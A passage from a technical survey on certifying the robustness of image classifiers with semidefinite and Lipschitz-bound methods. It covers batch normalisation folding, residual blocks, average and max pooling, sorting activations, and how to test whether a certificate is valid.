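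The definition that Hashemi and colleagues use also allows the two inputs to come from different sets, although they work out only the case where the sets are equal. Certification needs only comparisons with the original input, so one could narrow the slope ranges by fixing that input. For a ReLU with range [−1, 3] and an original pre-activation of 1, every chord from the original point has a slope between 0.5 and 1, instead of between 0 and 1.

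Local constants lose the main computational advantage of the global approach, because the ranges depend on the input and every image therefore needs its own semidefinite program. Searching over ε requires solving several per image. The matrix can still be smaller than in the lifted program, since stable neurons can be eliminated exactly.

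## Handling batch normalisation and residual connections

The programs described so far assume that each layer applies a fixed affine map to the output of the previous layer alone, then an activation to each coordinate. Fazlyab and colleagues state DeepSDP only for fully connected networks of this form. Many image classifiers violate this assumption by using batch normalisation or residual connections. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using statistics from the data, so the map may not be fixed. A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so a layer no longer depends only on the layer before it.

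### Folding batch normalisation into the weights

During training, batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale g and shift h. After training, networks normally use a stored mean m and variance s² instead. The operation on each feature is then

BN(y) = r(y − m) + h, where r = g/√(s² + δ),

and δ is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. With every quantity on the right fixed, this is an affine map, and one can merge it with a neighbouring linear layer. Let R be the diagonal matrix of the factors r.

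| Order of operations | New weights | New biases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, then normalisation | RW | R(b − m) + h |
| Normalisation, then linear layer | WR | b + W(h − Rm) |

The folded network computes the same function as the original, so every method described earlier applies to it, and the normalisation adds no relaxation error. A folded convolution is still a convolution, because R only rescales whole channels.

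Folding can produce very large weights. Suppose a neuron computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 over the training images. With g = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the factor r is about 95, so the weights 1 and −1 become 95 and −95. Over an ℓ∞ box of radius 0.1, the difference can change by 0.2 in either direction, and the normalised value by 19. Inputs in the box do reach both ends of this range, but if it is centred on zero, the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output up to 9.5 for an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The constant δ limits how large the weights can become, since r cannot exceed g/√δ, which is 316 for g = 1.

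Large factors do no harm if the next layer's weights are correspondingly small. For positive r, ReLU(rv) = r·ReLU(v), so dividing the next layer's weight by r cancels the scaling exactly, and the triangle bound is the same as before. The product of the layer norms does not benefit from this. Take

f(x) = 0.01·ReLU(100x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The first layer has norm 100 and the second has norm just over 1, so their product is about 100. The function equals ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), whose Lipschitz constant is √2. LipSDP gives √2 because each neuron's multiplier can compensate for that neuron's scale.

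### Where folding fails

If a deployed network still computes its statistics from the current batch, the score of one input depends on the others. Take a batch of two inputs in which some feature has the values a and b. With d = (a − b)/2, the normalised value for the first input is

d/√(d² + δ),

before the learned scale and shift. For a = 1 and b = 0.9 this is 0.998, and for a = 1 and b = 1.1 it is −0.998. The first input has not changed, but its feature has gone from one extreme to the other. A certificate for the version with stored statistics proves nothing about this network. A valid proof would have to cover every permitted value of the whole batch, and the normalisation would then be a nonlinear function of those values.

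Zero padding causes a less obvious error when normalisation is folded into the convolution that follows it. At the edge of an image, the convolution reads positions outside the image, which are usually set to zero. These zeros are added after normalisation, so they receive no shift, but the folded bias is calculated as if every position had received one.

For example, let the normalisation add 0.5 to each value of a one-dimensional signal, and let the filter add up three neighbours. The result is the sum of three original values plus 1.5 in the interior, but the sum of two plus 1.0 at the edge, where only two positions lie inside the signal. A uniform folded bias of 1.5 is therefore 0.5 too large at the edge, and a verifier that used it would bound a different network. One can give each edge position its own bias, or pad the unnormalised signal with −0.5, which normalises to zero. This problem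 doesn't arise when the normalisation follows the convolution, because it then acts on the result at every position.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance over the features of a single input. Each input's score then depends on that input alone, so a certificate for it is meaningful. But the scale changes with the input even after training, so the normalisation can't be folded into an adjacent linear layer as a fixed matrix.

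For n features, let cᵢ be feature i minus the mean of all the features. The output, before the learned scale and shift, is

yᵢ = cᵢ/s, where s = √((c₁² + … + cₙ²)/n + δ).

Bound propagation can handle this as a chain of simpler steps. Subtracting the mean is linear and therefore exact. The squares, the square root and the division each need their own bounding lines or intervals, and bounding them separately ignores the dependence between numerator and denominator. Suppose there are two features, one between 2.9 and 3.1 and the other between 0.9 and 1.1. Then c₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and so does s if we ignore δ. Dividing the intervals gives a range of 0.82 to 1.22 for y₁, although c₁ and s are always equal and y₁ is therefore always 1.

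A semidefinite program can keep more of the connection, because the definition is already quadratic once s is a variable:

s·yᵢ = cᵢ, n·s² = c₁² + … + cₙ² + nδ, s ≥ √δ.

These constraints describe the operation exactly before lifting. They also imply y₁² + … + yₙ² ≤ n, which one can add as a separate constraint. In the example, y₂ = −y₁, so this constraint gives y₁ ≤ 1 and removes all the error at the upper end.

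A global Lipschitz constant works poorly for layer normalisation. The derivative of y with respect to the input has norm at most 1/s, and s can be as small as √δ, so with δ = 10⁻⁵ the constant is 316. Over a convex region where s stays above 0.9, the constant is at most 1.11. A verifier therefore needs local bounds, most importantly a lower bound on s.

### Why the branches must share their input

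A residual block computes y = u + M(u), where M is a small network called the branch. The copy of u that bypasses M is the skip connection. The sum is linear and needs no relaxation, but both terms depend on the same u, so bounding them independently can give a very loose result.

For x between −1 and 1, the residual block x − ReLU(x) equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true range is [−1, 0]. Interval arithmetic bounds x by [−1, 1] and ReLU(x) by [0, 1], and subtracting these intervals gives [−2, 1]. To reach −2, x would have to be −1 in the skip connection and 1 in the branch.

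When the skip connection and the branch use the same variable x, the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on x − z. Since z ≥ x, the difference is at most 0. Since z ≤ (x + 1)/2, it is at least (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1. Bound propagation gives the same result if it adds the coefficients of x from the two paths, 1 from the skip and −½ from the branch, before minimising over x.

The interval method's error grows with depth. The output of x − ReLU(x) is never positive, so applying the block again leaves it unchanged. But each further block decreases the computed lower bound by 1, so after eight blocks interval arithmetic gives [−9, 1], while the true range is still [−1, 0].

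The S-procedure is also exact for this block, without using any range for the hidden neuron. The lower bound x − z ≥ −1 follows from the identity

1 + x − z = ½(1 − x²) + ½z² + ½(1 + x − z)² − z(z − x).

The first term on the right is nonnegative because x lies in the box, the next two are squares, and the last is zero for a ReLU.

### The skip term in the stacked program

In DeepSDP's stacked form, B**x** = φ(A**x** + b), A holds the weights and B selects the hidden outputs from the stacked vector **x**. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, extends DeepSDP to random inputs of which only the mean and covariance are known, and notes that residual blocks fit the same form. The block in that paper is

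xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) + xᵏ.

Moving the skip term to the left gives xᵏ⁺¹ − xᵏ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ), so the output of the activation is the difference between two consecutive entries of **x**. For two such layers, the block rows of B change from (0, I, 0) and (0, 0, I) to (−I, I, 0) and (0, −I, I), while A and b stay the same.

Many residual networks instead add the skip before an activation:

x² = φ(W¹x¹ + b¹ + x⁰).

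The skip term then goes in A, whose second block row becomes (I, W¹, 0), and B keeps its original form. If the skip connection includes a matrix S, which is necessary when the two layers have different widths, S replaces I in either version.

The proof of the bound still holds because it never uses the particular form of A and B. At any true state of the network, B**x** still equals φ(A**x** + b), so the quadratic form of the activation matrix M_mid is still nonnegative. The input matrix is unchanged, and so is the output matrix unless the final scores include a skip term, in which case the output matrix must include it too. The S-procedure then applies as before.

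In Kishida's form, activation constraints such as z ≥ 0 apply to the difference xᵏ⁺¹ − xᵏ, not to xᵏ⁺¹. For example, the block x + ReLU(x) outputs −1 at x = −1, so a program that required the block's output to be nonnegative would exclude an actual state and could issue a false certificate. Hidden ranges and coupling constraints must also be applied to the right quantities.

A batch normalisation placed after the sum also belongs in A. The next pre-activation becomes W(Ry + h − Rm) + b, an affine function of the unnormalised sum y, and y stays available for the next skip connection. Folding the normalisation into the last layer of the branch would rescale the branch but not the skip, and would also change the copy of the sum that goes to the next skip connection.

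### Carrying the skipped signal between blocks

LayerSDP splits the large semidefinite matrix by layers, which requires each constraint to use only neighbouring layers. With a residual connection such as x² = ReLU(W¹x¹ + b¹ + x⁰), the equality for a neuron in the last layer contains the product of its output and the skipped value from x⁰. The block for layers 1 and 2 does not include this product, so the original split no longer represents the constraint.

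The fix is to keep the layer where the skip starts in the block. If all three layers have 500 neurons, the side of the block rises from 1,001 to 1,501 and the number of distinct entries from 501,501 to 1,127,251. When the skip passes over more layers, every block it spans must include the starting layer. For example, a skip from layer 0 to layer 3 forms a loop of four nodes with the chain of layers, and the matrix completion theorem requires an extra link between two nodes that are not neighbours. Using one block for layers 0, 1 and 2 and another for layers 0, 2 and 3 links layers 0 and 2, so the split again leaves the relaxation as tight as it was.

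Between residual blocks, the skipped signal does not make the matrix larger. If the network uses u only to form the sum y = u + M(u), then everything later depends on y alone. A program can therefore treat y as the shared layer and cut the matrix there. Kishida's single-layer blocks have this property at every layer, since each xᵏ⁺¹ already contains the skip. The size of the matrix depends on how many signals cross the cut, not on how many skip connections the network has.

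The sparse cone program of Maleki and colleagues has a similar problem because it includes only products within a layer or between adjacent layers. An identity skip before the activation adds to each ReLU equality one product between layers further apart. Replacing this product with interval limits, as the program does for other omitted products, would be valid but loose. Since there is only one such product per neuron, a modified program could represent them all explicitly, adding 500 products for a layer of 500 neurons.

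### The Lipschitz constant of a sum

If the branch M has Lipschitz constant γ, the triangle inequality for norms gives

‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δu‖ + ‖ΔM‖ ≤ (1 + γ)‖Δu‖.

If the residual branch has Lipschitz constant γ, the whole block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + γ. This bound is exact for x + ReLU(x), whose slope reaches 2. The bound is also 2 for x − ReLU(x), although the slope never exceeds 1, because the bound allows for a branch that reinforces the skip connection, while this branch cancels it for positive x. Eight x − ReLU(x) blocks in a row still have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but multiplying their bounds gives 2⁸ = 256.

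LipLT, the method introduced in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, corrects part of this by using the fact that activations do not decrease. Write the block as Hx + Gφ(Wx), with slopes between 0 and 1. Replacing φ(v) by v/2 + ψ(v) moves half of the activation into the linear part and leaves a function ψ whose slopes lie between −½ and ½. The bound becomes

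‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖.

This is never larger than the simple bound ‖H‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖. For x − ReLU(x), where H = 1, G = −1 and W = 1, it gives ½ + ½ = 1. The paper extends the method to many blocks with a recursion that keeps products of the linear parts together instead of multiplying separate bounds. The recursion still gives 1 for any number of copies of this block. The number of matrix norms grows with the square of the number of layers, but a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel.

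All of these formulas need a true upper bound on the norms of the weight matrices. Power iteration, the usual method, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can give a false certificate. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a sequence that approaches the norm from above. The method repeatedly replaces a matrix G by GᵀG (using the conjugate transpose if G is complex) and takes a root of the sum of its squared entries. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, the first three values are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. One step of power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives 1.844.

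For convolutions, the method applies the sequence to small matrices obtained by a Fourier transform, which assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Most networks use zero padding instead. The method still gives a valid bound for them if the image is padded with enough extra zeros that nothing wraps around, because adding zeros does not change the norm of the input and cropping the result cannot increase the norm of the output. A folded batch normalisation only rescales the rows or columns of the small matrices.

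### A matrix condition for residual blocks

Pauli and colleagues extend LipSDP to residual blocks in their 2024 method, GLipSDP. For the block y = u + W₂φ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂, they look for matrices X₀ and X₁ such that

ΔuᵀX₀Δu ≥ ΔyᵀX₁Δy

for every pair of inputs. With a diagonal matrix T of nonnegative multipliers, this follows if the matrix with block rows

(X₀ − X₁, −W₁ᵀT − X₁W₂), (−TW₁ − W₂ᵀX₁, 2T − W₂ᵀX₁W₂)

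is positive semidefinite. For x − ReLU(x), setting X₀, X₁ and T all to 1 gives the identity matrix with its first diagonal entry replaced by 0. The condition holds, and it proves the exact constant 1.

In a deeper network, the X₁ of one block becomes the X₀ of the next. The first matrix is L²I and the last is I, so chaining the inequalities proves the Lipschitz bound L. The matrices in between bound how much a change in each direction can still grow, which a single number per block cannot do. For example, suppose one block replaces u₁ by u₁ + ReLU(u₁) and leaves u₂ alone, and the next does the same to u₂. Each block has Lipschitz constant 2, so multiplying the constants gives a bound of 4. Since the second block stretches only u₂, the intermediate matrix can be diag(1, 4). The chain then starts from 4I and proves L = 2, which is exact.

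### Results on residual networks

Ma, Wang and Bai applied their linear multi-neuron method to the largest residual networks among the recent results, which have 22,000 neurons. The section on smooth activations describes the method and gives its running time on these networks, but not the share of images certified.

Pauli and colleagues use semidefinite methods to bound the Lipschitz constants of two 18-layer residual networks trained on MNIST, both about 96% accurate. FC-R18 has eight residual blocks of fully connected layers with 64 neurons each. C-R18 has eight convolutional blocks with 16 channels and uses pooling. The lower bounds in the first row come from a search for pairs of inputs, so the true constants cannot be smaller.

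| | FC-R18 | C-R18 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from search | 13.32 | 15.3 |
| GLipSDP, whole network | 13.64 | 101.4 |
| LipLT | 18.62 | 132.0 |
| GLipSDP for each part, multiplied | 24.37 | 176.3 |
| LipSDP for each branch, with the 1 + γ rule, multiplied | 24.89 | Not reported |
| Product of norms | 25.97 | 343.1 |

On FC-R18, the whole-network bound is within 2.5% of the true constant. In the table, replacing the 1 + γ rule with the residual matrix condition, while still analysing each block separately, lowers the bound by only 2%. Analysing the blocks together lowers it by another 44%. For this trained network, most of the looseness therefore comes from multiplying separate bounds rather than from the 1 + γ rule, although the small example x − ReLU(x) might suggest otherwise. The joint analysis took 229 seconds on a laptop, compared with 4 seconds for the separate one.

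The result for C-R18 is much less conclusive because the upper bound is 6.6 times the lower bound. Part of the gap may come from the search, which is not guaranteed to find the steepest part of the network. The method also loses precision on convolutions because it uses the same matrix at every image position and treats the image as part of an infinite grid. An image with margin 10 would get a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.52 on FC-R18 and 0.07 on C-R18. Pauli and colleagues report constants but not verified accuracy, so the table alone is not enough to determine how many images could be certified for either network.

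Another approach builds the guarantee into the block. The LipLT paper describes an earlier design, SLL, whose layers for ReLU have the form

h(x) = x − WᵀT·ReLU(Wx), with T positive and diagonal.

If 2T − TWWᵀT is positive semidefinite, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For example, in one dimension, W = 1 and T = 2 give x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, whereas the 1 + γ rule would give a bound of 3. A stack of such layers also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

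The paper compares published results for SLL with results from its own training method, which uses LipLT bounds on ordinary convolutional networks. The ℓ2 radius is 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SLL, 27 layers | 71.2% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 8 layers | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 26.6% | 19.5% |
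| Tiny-ImageNet | Convolutional, 10 layers | 24.0% | 18.0% |

Neither architecture does better on both data sets, and the training methods differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether the residual connections themselves help or hurt. It does show that a 27-layer residual network can reach verified accuracy above 60% on CIFAR-10 if its weights satisfy the certificate's condition from the start. An ordinary residual network's weights have no such constraint, and its certificate depends on how well the analysis tracks the shared signal through every block.

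## Handling average and max pooling

Convolutional networks often shrink their images between layers. A pooling layer does this by replacing each small window of values, commonly 2 × 2, with a single number, separately in each channel. Average pooling outputs the window's mean, and max pooling outputs its largest value. The distance between neighbouring windows, called the stride, usually equals the window's width, so the windows tile the image without overlapping.

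### Averaging is a linear map

Average pooling is linear and adds no relaxation error. The mean of four values, for example, is a sum with weights of ¼. An activation usually separates the pooling from the convolution before it, but one can merge it with the linear layer that follows, as with batch normalisation. A 2 × 2 average followed by a 3 × 3 convolution equals a single convolution with a 6 × 6 filter and stride 2, in which each original weight w becomes a 2 × 2 block of weights w/4.

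At the edges, some implementations of average pooling average only the pixels inside the image, while others also count the padding zeros. The matrix that represents the pooling must use the same rule as the deployed network.

### Why the maximum needs other constraints

Sector and slope constraints describe a function with one input and one output. For y = max(a, b), the value of a does not determine y. When a = 0, y is 0 if b = −1 and 1 if b = 1. The possible pairs (a, y) fill the region on or above the line y = a, and no sector contains that region. No slope constraint holds either, because y can change with b while a is fixed.

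Max pooling is still piecewise linear, since the output y equals the largest input. Exact methods can therefore branch on which input is largest, and the input ranges often rule out some candidates in advance. Suppose the four inputs of a window have the ranges [0.6, 0.9], [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.7] and [−0.3, 0.4]. The first input is always at least 0.6, so the second and fourth can never be the largest. A relaxation can drop them and describe the maximum of the first and third. If only one candidate remains, y equals that input and the layer adds no error.

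### Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs

The identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

turns the maximum of two numbers into a ReLU with a skip connection. For a 2 × 2 window, one takes the maximum of each of two pairs and then the maximum of the two results, which needs three ReLUs. A window of n values needs n − 1. Any ReLU verifier that accepts skip connections can handle the rewritten network.

If a ReLU layer comes just before max pooling, it helps to swap the two. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the maximum of several ReLU outputs equals the ReLU of the maximum input. For a 24 × 24 image with 2 × 2 windows, the swap reduces the number of ReLUs from 576 to 144. The pooling still needs 432 comparisons, so the total number of ReLUs and comparisons falls from 1,008 to 576. The swap is also valid for sigmoid and tanh, but not for GELU, which decreases for some inputs.

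As the first section noted, the triangle relaxation is loose for this rewritten maximum. For a and b in [−1, 1], the difference a − b ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangle gives

y ≤ b + (a − b + 2)/2 = 1 + (a + b)/2.

This allows y = 2 at a = b = 1, although the true maximum is 1. The error grows with each level of the tree. For a 2 × 2 window with inputs in [−1, 1], the first two comparisons give results in [−1, 2]. Their difference lies in [−3, 3], so the last comparison allows y = 3.5. For a 4 × 4 window, which needs four levels, the upper bound is 9.125.

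### Quadratic constraints on the maximum

The maximum of two numbers also has an exact quadratic description:

y ≥ a, y ≥ b, (y − a)(y − b) = 0.

The equality forces y to equal one of the inputs, and the inequalities rule out the smaller one. These are the three ReLU constraints with z = y − b and v = a − b, so a semidefinite program gives the same bound with either encoding.

In the lifted program, a, b and y become vectors, and y lies on the sphere that has the segment from a to b as a diameter. The largest value of y·e, where e is the unit vector that represents 1, is therefore

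((a + b)·e + |a − b|)/2.

The box constraints limit a and b to length 1, so |a + b|² + |a − b|² is at most 4. Since (a + b)·e is at most |a + b|, the bound is at most (|a + b| + |a − b|)/2, which is at most √2. The program reaches √2 when a and b are unit vectors at 45 degrees on either side of e. An identity proves the same bound without vectors:

√2 − y = (√2/4)[(1 − a²) + (1 − b²) − 2(y − a)(y − b) + 2(y − (a + b)/2 − 1/√2)² + ½(a + b − √2)²].

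Every term in the brackets is nonnegative or zero for a true maximum.

Both bounds on y are looser than the one from interval arithmetic, which gives y ≤ 1 because neither input exceeds 1. Adding this inequality makes the largest value of y exact in both relaxations, so the encoding of max pooling has to include it. In a tree, every intermediate maximum needs its own upper bound, or the differences at the next level will have ranges that are too wide.

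The plain limit does not remove all the error, because a margin may depend on y at other inputs.

| Constraints on y = max(a, b), with a and b in [−1, 1] | Largest y | Largest y at a = b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 1 | −0.5 |
| y ≤ 1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU with triangle | 2 | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite program | 1.414 | 0.366 |
| Semidefinite program with y ≤ 1 | 1 | 0.366 |
| Smallest convex region | 1 | 0 |

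The smallest convex region adds the inequality y ≤ a + b + 1, which holds because y, the larger of a and b, equals their sum minus the smaller one, and the smaller one is at least −1. The inequality is linear, so either program can include it.

### Four inputs at once

With four inputs, the direct description would need the equality

(y − x₁)(y − x₂)(y − x₃)(y − x₄) = 0,

which has degree four and does not fit into a quadratic constraint. Setting the product of just two factors to zero would be wrong. For the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0), y is 1, and (y − x₂)(y − x₃) is also 1.

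A tree avoids the problem by comparing two values at a time. The alternative is to introduce selector variables s₁ to s₄, one for each input, with

sᵢ ≥ 0, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1, y ≥ xᵢ, sᵢ(y − xᵢ) = 0.

At least one selector is positive, and the equality for that selector forces y to equal the corresponding input. Boyer and colleagues use similar variables to choose the rival class. For each 2 × 2 window, the selector encoding adds five variables, including y, while the tree adds three.

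Mixed-integer programs also use selectors, but restrict them to 0 or 1 and replace the products with linear inequalities. For two inputs in [−1, 1] and a single selector s, the inequalities are y ≤ a + 2(1 − s) and y ≤ b + 2s. If s can take fractional values, averaging the two gives y ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2, the same bound as the triangle's. This encoding therefore also needs the limit y ≤ 1.

### Direct linear bounds

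Bound propagation needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on y. Any input is a valid lower bound, and so is any weighted average of the inputs. For the upper bound, let x₁ be the input with the largest upper limit u₁, let l₁ be its lower limit, and let u₂ be the second largest upper limit. If l₁ < u₂, then y is at most max(x₁, u₂), a convex function of x₁, and the chord between its ends gives

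y ≤ u₂ + (u₁ − u₂)(x₁ − l₁)/(u₁ − l₁).

When every input lies in [−1, 1], the direct bound reduces to y ≤ 1, with no tree and no accumulated error. In other cases, the tree can be tighter at some inputs. For example, if a lies in [−1, 1] and b in [−1, 0.2], the direct bound is 0.6 + 0.4a, and the ReLU rewriting gives 0.75 + 0.625a + 0.375b. At a = 1 and b = 0.2, where the true value is 1, the direct bound is 1 and the ReLU bound is 1.45. At a = b = −1, where the true value is −1, the direct bound is 0.2 and the ReLU bound is −0.25. A linear or semidefinite program can include both inequalities, while one pass of bound propagation can use only one.

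Two methods bound max pooling directly with linear functions. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) introduces Ti-Lin and reports more precise certified bounds than five earlier methods. Ti-Lin also changes the linear bounds for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, so the overall gain can't be attributed to its pooling bounds alone. MaxLin, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), computes its linear bounds from the largest and second largest limits of the inputs. The paper claims tighter approximations and better efficiency, and the method applies to several perturbation norms. Because both methods are linear, their results do not show how much quadratic constraints on the maximum would add.

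Ti-Lin and MaxLin accept max pooling directly. SDP-CROWN would first need the max pooling rewritten in terms of ReLUs. For Lipschitz bounds, GLipSDP handles both average and max pooling, while LipSDP has no constraint for the maximum.

### Pooling in a Lipschitz bound

LipSDP's approach requires constraints on the differences between two inputs. Write Δxᵢ for the change in value i of a window and Δy for the change in the output. For non-overlapping windows of n values, Pauli and colleagues use

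Δy² ≤ (Δx₁² + … + Δxₙ²)/n for average pooling,
Δy² ≤ Δx₁² + … + Δxₙ² for max pooling.

The Lipschitz constants are therefore 1/√n for average pooling and 1 for max pooling. Two 2 × 2 average-pooling layers multiply the network's bound by ¼, while two max-pooling layers leave it unchanged. The smaller bound alone does not make average pooling better for certification, because averaging can also shrink the margins.

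The two layers also differ in the multipliers they allow. Let **x**ₛ be the vector of all channel values at position s of the window, and let **y** be the vector of pooled values. For average pooling and any positive semidefinite matrix T,

Δ**y**ᵀTΔ**y** ≤ (1/n) Σₛ Δ**x**ₛᵀTΔ**x**ₛ.

This holds because averaging commutes with any linear mixing of the channels. One can write T as LᵀL, apply L to the channels before pooling instead of after, and use the constraint for each mixed channel separately.

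T has to be diagonal because taking the maximum does not commute with mixing channels. Suppose a window has two positions, with channel values (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second, so the pooled values are (1, 1). Raising both channels at the first position by 1 changes the pooled values to (2, 1). The non-diagonal T with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) measures the squared difference between the changes in the two channels, which is 0 at both positions but 1 in the output. Without the factor 1/n, the inequality would then read 1 ≤ 0. The coupling in LipSDP-Network failed for the same reason.

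Restricting the matrix to be diagonal discards information about the direction of a change. For example, if two channels are identical and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. With average pooling, the full matrix above gives a Lipschitz bound of 0, but with max pooling, the best diagonal matrix is 2I, which gives a bound of 2.

The ReLU rewriting can be tighter than the norm constraint for max pooling. Its slope constraint for two inputs is equivalent to

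(Δy − Δa)(Δy − Δb) ≤ 0,

which means that the change in the maximum lies between the changes in the two inputs. If both inputs rise by 1, this constraint forces y to rise by exactly 1, while the norm constraint allows √2. The disadvantage is that larger windows need a tree of such constraints with a multiplier for each comparison, whereas Pauli and colleagues use one multiplier per channel.

Pauli and colleagues tested GLipSDP on two versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with average pooling for MNIST and max pooling for CIFAR-10. GLipSDP gave the lowest upper bound for both networks when it analysed each one as a whole. When they divided the networks into parts and multiplied the parts' bounds, LipSDP gave lower bounds than GLipSDP. They attribute this to GLipSDP's compact description of convolutions, so the comparison is not evidence against its pooling constraints.

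### Overlapping windows

Some networks, such as AlexNet, use pooling windows wider than the stride, so one input can belong to several windows and change several outputs at once. For example, if the windows are (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃) and x₂ is the largest value, raising x₂ by 1 raises both maxima by 1, so the output vector moves by √2.

If each input belongs to at most k windows, adding up the constraints for all the windows counts each Δxᵢ² at most k times, so the Lipschitz constant of max pooling is at most √k. With 3 × 3 windows, a pixel can belong to four windows if the stride is 2, which gives a bound of 2, and to nine if the stride is 1, which gives a bound of 3. Both bounds are exact if the image is large enough, since a single pixel can be the maximum of every window that contains it.

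For average pooling, the same count gives a bound of √(k/n), which is 2/3 for 3 × 3 windows with stride 2. Computing the norm of the pooling matrix gives a tighter bound of 5/9. Non-overlapping 3 × 3 windows have a constant of 1/3.

Ignoring the overlap between pooling windows makes a certificate unsound. Using 1 instead of 2 for an overlapping max-pooling layer in a product of layer constants, such as the one Delattre and colleagues compute, would halve the bound and make the certified radius twice as large as can be proved.

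*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains convolutional networks to satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound and allows overlapping pooling windows. The method's matrix condition treats a convolution, its activation and the pooling as one layer. It multiplies the matrix that measures changes in the output by the square of the pooling constant. For layers with max pooling, the method constructs the weights so that this matrix is diagonal.

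### Sorting activations

GroupSort activations divide the neurons of a layer into groups and sort the values within each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Like max pooling, these activations need constraints on several inputs at once.

For a proof about a single input, MaxMin can be encoded with the quadratic constraints for the maximum and one linear equation. If y is the maximum of a and b, the minimum is a + b − y.

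For differences between two inputs, GLipSDP extends the joint constraints for MaxMin, which rely on distances and sums, to groups of any size. Pauli and colleagues give each group a multiplier matrix of the form

λI + γ**11**ᵀ, with λ ≥ 0 and γ of either sign,

where **1** is a vector of ones. The λ term uses the fact that sorting never increases distances. The γ term compares the squared changes in the sums before and after sorting, which are always equal, so its multiplier can have either sign. For MaxMin, the matrix has λ + γ on the diagonal and γ elsewhere. It can therefore weight a change in the sum of the pair differently from a change in the difference, which a diagonal matrix cannot do.

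A single shared ReLU also avoids the loose Lipschitz bound of √2 that comes from describing MaxMin with two separate ReLUs. With z = ReLU(a − b), the maximum is b + z and the minimum is a − z. The changes then satisfy

(Δb + Δz)² + (Δa − Δz)² = Δa² + Δb² + 2Δz(Δz − Δa + Δb).

The slope constraint makes the last term at most 0, so the bound is 1, which is exact. For larger groups, one can build the sort from such comparisons. Sorting four values takes five comparisons, while the group constraint still needs only λ and γ.

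## Checking that a certificate is valid

The proofs so far show that the margin is positive if the constraints hold for every state the network can reach, and if the multipliers have the right signs and make the matrix semidefinite. They also assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic. A program can therefore print "certified" without a valid proof if a person coded a constraint incorrectly, if the solver's multipliers slightly violate their conditions, or if the network rounds its computations. Any one of these errors can invalidate the certificate, even if the other two are absent.

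### Testing the constraints and the bound

Checking that no constraint excludes a real state involves running inputs from the perturbation set through the network, recording every pre-activation and output, and evaluating each constraint on the recorded values. Evaluating the constraints one at a time is best, because a large positive term in a weighted sum can hide a negative one. The sample should include corners of the box and the final points found by attacks, because random points in many dimensions rarely drive a neuron to the ends of its range.

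This test catches errors such as the missing diag(λ) term in the printed ReLU matrix and the hidden limits that skip the ReLU step. It detects the invalid coupling in LipSDP-Network only if it samples pairs of inputs, because that constraint concerns differences.

Passing the test does not prove that the constraint is valid. Suppose a program couples GELU neurons with an upper slope limit of 1.12 instead of the correct 1.1289. Only chords close to v = √2 violate the constraint, and two pre-activations drawn uniformly from [−3, 3] give such a chord about 1.3% of the time. A test of 100 random pairs therefore has about a 27% chance of missing the error.

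The bound also needs a test. A lower bound on the margin must not exceed the margin at any permitted input, so the bound is wrong if an attack finds a permitted input with a smaller margin. Suppose a faulty program computes 1.9 as the upper bound on z₁ + z₂ in the two-neuron network with c = 2.5. It then reports a margin of at least 0.6, but the margin at (1, 0) is 0.5. A test that looks only for misclassified inputs would miss this error, because the network classifies every permitted input correctly.

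Comparing percentages is a weaker check than comparing margins. On one fully connected MNIST network, Dathathri and colleagues certified 85.2% of the images, and 86.4% survived their attack. An error that falsely certified another 2% would have been noticeable, because the certified total would have exceeded 86.4%. On their larger attack-trained CIFAR-10 network, they certified 32.8% and 64.0% survived, so an error could have falsely certified almost a third of the images without pushing the total past 64.0%.

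Two further tests don't require an adversarial attack. The first is to set the perturbation radius to zero, where the bound should equal the network's margin on the original input, up to solver error. The second is to compute the exact worst-case margin of small random networks, with a handful of neurons each, by splitting every ReLU into its active and inactive cases. The certified lower bound must not exceed this margin.

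### Repairing nearly feasible multipliers

A checker should take only the multipliers from the solver, because neither an unconverged lifted matrix nor the solver's own copy of the semidefinite matrix is safe to use. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* reports that the commercial solver MOSEK returned solutions that slightly violated equality constraints, and that one of its settings permits negative eigenvalues. The checker should set any multipliers with the wrong sign to zero, then rebuild the semidefinite matrix from the multipliers and the network's weights.

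If the rebuilt matrix M has a small positive eigenvalue, the correction from the section on larger networks still gives a valid bound. Suppose that M comes from a DeepSDP proof, in the form that Fazlyab and colleagues use, that an output y is at most d. If its largest eigenvalue is δ > 0 and the stacked vector s satisfies ‖s‖² ≤ R for every real state, then

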